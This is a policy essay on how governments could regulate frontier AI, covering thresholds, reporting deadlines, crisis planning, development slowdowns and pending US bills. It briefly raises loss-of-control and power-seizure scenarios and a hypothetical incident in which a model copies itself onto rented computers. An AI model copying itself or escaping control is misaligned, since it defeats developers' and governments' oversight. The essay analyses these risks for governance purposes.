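Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Officials can find the figure in a company's accounts, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of leading models. In 2025, they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

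They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. With medicines, regulators approve each product individually, since a change in the manufacturer's procedures rarely makes a medicine that has already left the factory more dangerous.

Under such a rule, a developer might have to disclose regularly whether any of its models, including unreleased ones, had shown major new abilities or dangerous tendencies. Nobody would need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The rule could also cover dangers that do not come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging security systems or a spy stealing research secrets. It could apply during testing too, which would close the gap in the AI Act that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

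One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries so that each stayed under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, however, a spending threshold would miss the smaller companies that build them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have "any very good answer" for how to regulate those companies.

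Legislators have begun to combine these approaches. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 used the same revenue figure, according to a news story on ArcaMax. A hybrid rule is less likely to burden a university or a start-up, but it still has some of the problems of counting compute.

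### Changing rules without a new statute

Any threshold will eventually be wrong, so the time it takes to correct one matters as much as its initial value. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. An amendment could therefore take effect in well under a year, while the Act took more than three years to pass.

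The EU used a looser method for the detailed duties of general-purpose AI developers. The Act requires them, in general terms, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how. They began in the autumn of 2024 and published the code in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the Act and persuade the EU AI Office that their own methods are good enough.

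Delegation lets an agency change a rule without waiting for a legislature, but somebody in the agency still has to notice that the rule is out of date, and the EU AI Office has few people to spare. Officials may also change a rule for bad reasons, with less public debate than a statute would get. The objection period gives elected politicians a veto over the Commission but delays changes by a few months.

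Legislators can also commit to revisiting a law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so even an urgent recommendation would have to wait for the legislature. An expiry clause is stronger because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. The June draft in Congress had one for its most disputed part, the freeze on state laws about AI development, which would have expired after three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

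The American record on expiry clauses is mixed. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 temporary provisions of the Patriot Act permanent, so an expiry date does not guarantee that emergency powers will end. In July 2023 it let a programme lapse that was meant to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, although the danger had not diminished. An AI law could lapse in the same way if political deadlock prevented its renewal.

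Soft law is the quickest to change, because it does not have to be passed into law. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the law professor Gary Marchant describes a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI that he compiled with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Governments had set up more of the programmes than any other type of organisation.

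Marchant still prefers soft law to waiting for binding law. When he wrote, the United States had no law specific to nanotechnology, fifteen years after some people had insisted that only binding law could govern it. The soft-law programmes that worked best had credible indirect enforcement. For example, leading journals require stem-cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards before publishing their work. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to cover those that ignore a safety code.

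But Marchant concedes that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, and holding back a frontier model greatly reduces profits. His survey also predates the main promises about frontier models. The White House accord at least has public deadlines and outside auditors, which puts it ahead of most programmes in his database.

### Reporting what happens inside companies

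Reporting duties are meant to produce good evidence sooner. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. It also requires them to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers that sign the EU code send the EU AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model.

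Both also set deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
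| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are short by legislative standards, but most of them start only after something has gone wrong. If a developer's tests show that a model can help make a virus, that is not an incident, so officials might not learn about the result until the next quarterly summary or the report at release. By then, the company may have decided what to do. California can also fine a company only up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold.

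Publishing a safety framework has become the most common requirement for frontier developers, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around it. Many campaigners consider this too weak. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government, instead of the companies, to decide what counts as safe, and compulsory independent audits to check compliance.

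Mengesha and colleagues make the more practical objection that reporting laws assume whoever receives a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. California's emergency services office knows a great deal about wildfires and earthquakes, but it would need outside experts if a developer reported that a model had copied itself onto rented computers.

### Preparing without a forecast

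Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then plan for those near the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans had not anticipated a coronavirus like the one that causes Covid-19, which people without symptoms can spread. The register's methods suit AI even less. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate the likelihood of most AI dangers well enough to rank them.

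They propose capability-based planning, in which a government asks what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, without asking which crisis is likeliest. (The "capabilities" here are the government's, not the model's.) Armed forces and emergency planners already work this way. The method has four steps:

1. Choose broad types of crisis. Mengesha and colleagues used cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that helps a few people to seize power.
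2. Vary each type along three yes-or-no questions. For a cyberattack, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. Three questions give 2^3, or eight, combinations.
3. List what a government might have to do, with each item pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model.
4. Judge each item against each scenario. Raters decide whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could do it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could take its place. They then score how well it would work and how much it would harm bystanders.

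A government can then look for abilities that help in many scenarios, or that matter most in the worst ones, without estimating how likely any scenario is.

The pilot's research team rated only 13 of its 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the results are better evidence that the method is workable than of which abilities a government should acquire. All but one of the 13 would generally need advance preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, but mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them could fail.

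Capability-based planning does not depend on forecasts, but someone still has to judge which scenarios to use. Of the 15 national scenarios that American planners used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed their list of abilities. Rating 65 items against all 28 scenarios would also require 1,820 judgments from each rater, most of them about things no government has tried. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not provide a way to decide when to spend money on an ability that may never be needed.

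A government can start with two steps that need few resources. It can name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and it can check that officials have working contacts with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. Chatham House's study of past crises found that governments tended to build such networks during the emergency rather than beforehand.

Developers could prepare too. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). A shutdown works against almost any danger, foreseen or not, from a model running on the developer's own machines. It does not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and it could be expensive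 if hospitals and banks relied on the model.

### Slowing development

Every government procedure becomes more useful if capabilities arrive more slowly. On 2 December 2026, two Democrats and one Republican in the House released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would let CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as compute. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

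The benefit could be large. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A limit that held the doubling time at eight months would spread that growth over two years. The extra year is about as long as SB 53 took to take effect after it was introduced.

But officials would need a way to measure growth. METR already finds the longest time horizons hard to measure, and a developer could make a model seem less capable by testing it carelessly. Limits on compute are easier to check, but they do not stop a company from finding a more efficient training method.

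SB 27, a California bill introduced in early December, bases its rules mainly on inputs to AI development. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can devote to frontier AI research and development. It would also bar a developer from using a model internally to automate that research for a set period after last changing the model's weights. Both measures would begin on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. California's laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so an April start would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

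Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That danger remains, but he now accepts it because he thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself rapidly. His support therefore depends on a forecast, even though the bill's rules do not.

A single company can also slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

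In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group that published the analysis of SB 27, estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped training, so most of the work that leads to new capabilities goes on as before. The estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the delay to postpone those capabilities by a month.

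The company can still use the six weeks to fix its security, whether or not the delay postpones the next dangerous ability. For governments, the main lesson is that a delay binding every large American developer would gain much more time than a delay at one of them, though less than its full length if foreign developers kept going.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

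| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before any advanced model's release | Government safety standards, plus power to block releases and limit growth |
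| What could start soonest | Blocking, once the regulator exists | Licensing, once the regulator and testers exist | Emergency orders, almost immediately |
| What would take longest | Building a supply of approved testers | Building a supply of approved testers | Most other measures, after 18 months |

SAFE AI has the clearest timetable. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as it became law. This power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Officials would have to recognise such a danger with their existing testers during the 18-month wait for new evaluators. At the latest pace reported by METR, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 23-fold in that time. Hashim and colleagues call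 this delay the draft's biggest problem.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on a market of independent testers. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes this approach, said of the July version of FRONTIER that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work, and that testers accountable for real-world outcomes could adapt faster (Capitol Releases). But the market barely exists yet. Reviewing an earlier framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent. It adds that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. Neither independent nor government testing is likely to be fully running within six months of a law passing.

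Giving officials the power to act quickly can also involve political trade-offs. The version of FRONTIER that Obernolte introduced in July would have let officials suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. SAFE AI is now the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

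All unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to introduce them again before any of these timetables can begin.

### If testers find a dangerous ability in January

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 a developer's own testers find that a model due for release in February can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The model is still on the developer's machines. The table shows how each design could help. The entries for pending bills apply only if legislators pass them unusually quickly.

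| Design | What it could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Tell the Commission that the model exists, but not what it can do | Before the discovery |
| The company's own trigger policy | Delay the release or add safeguards, if the company accepts that the model has crossed its threshold | The same day |
| Crisis plans made in advance | Have a named agency alert hospitals and companies that make synthetic DNA | Within days |
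| SB 53 and the EU code | Put the finding in front of officials through a risk summary or model report | By the February release, or within about three months |
| SAFE AI emergency order | Stop the release | Soon after the bill becomes law |
| SB 27 | Slow work on the next model | 1 April 2027 |
| A change to the EU threshold | Place smaller models under the same duties | Mid-2027 or later |
| SAFE AI safety standards | Make every new frontier model meet government standards | July 2028, if the bill passed in January |

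In January, then, the release would depend mostly on the company. If it told AISI or CAISI what it had found, government testers could check the result and help design safeguards before February. If it kept quiet, officials might not learn of the finding under the law until the model was already on sale. American officials who did find out would have to improvise, as they did with the export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

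A statutory trigger rule would help most here, because the model is still under control and the response is simple. Congress could pass one without specifying a date or a model. The rule would need only a description of the ability that triggers it, a test run by someone other than the developer, and an official with the power to delay the release while the developer appeals.

The situation is much worse if the company published the model's weights in December and an outsider makes the same discovery in January. Governments cannot recall the copies, and slowing the next model would not help with this one. They could still screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for unusual outbreaks, and get vaccines and protective equipment to hospitals, but only if they had started long before January.
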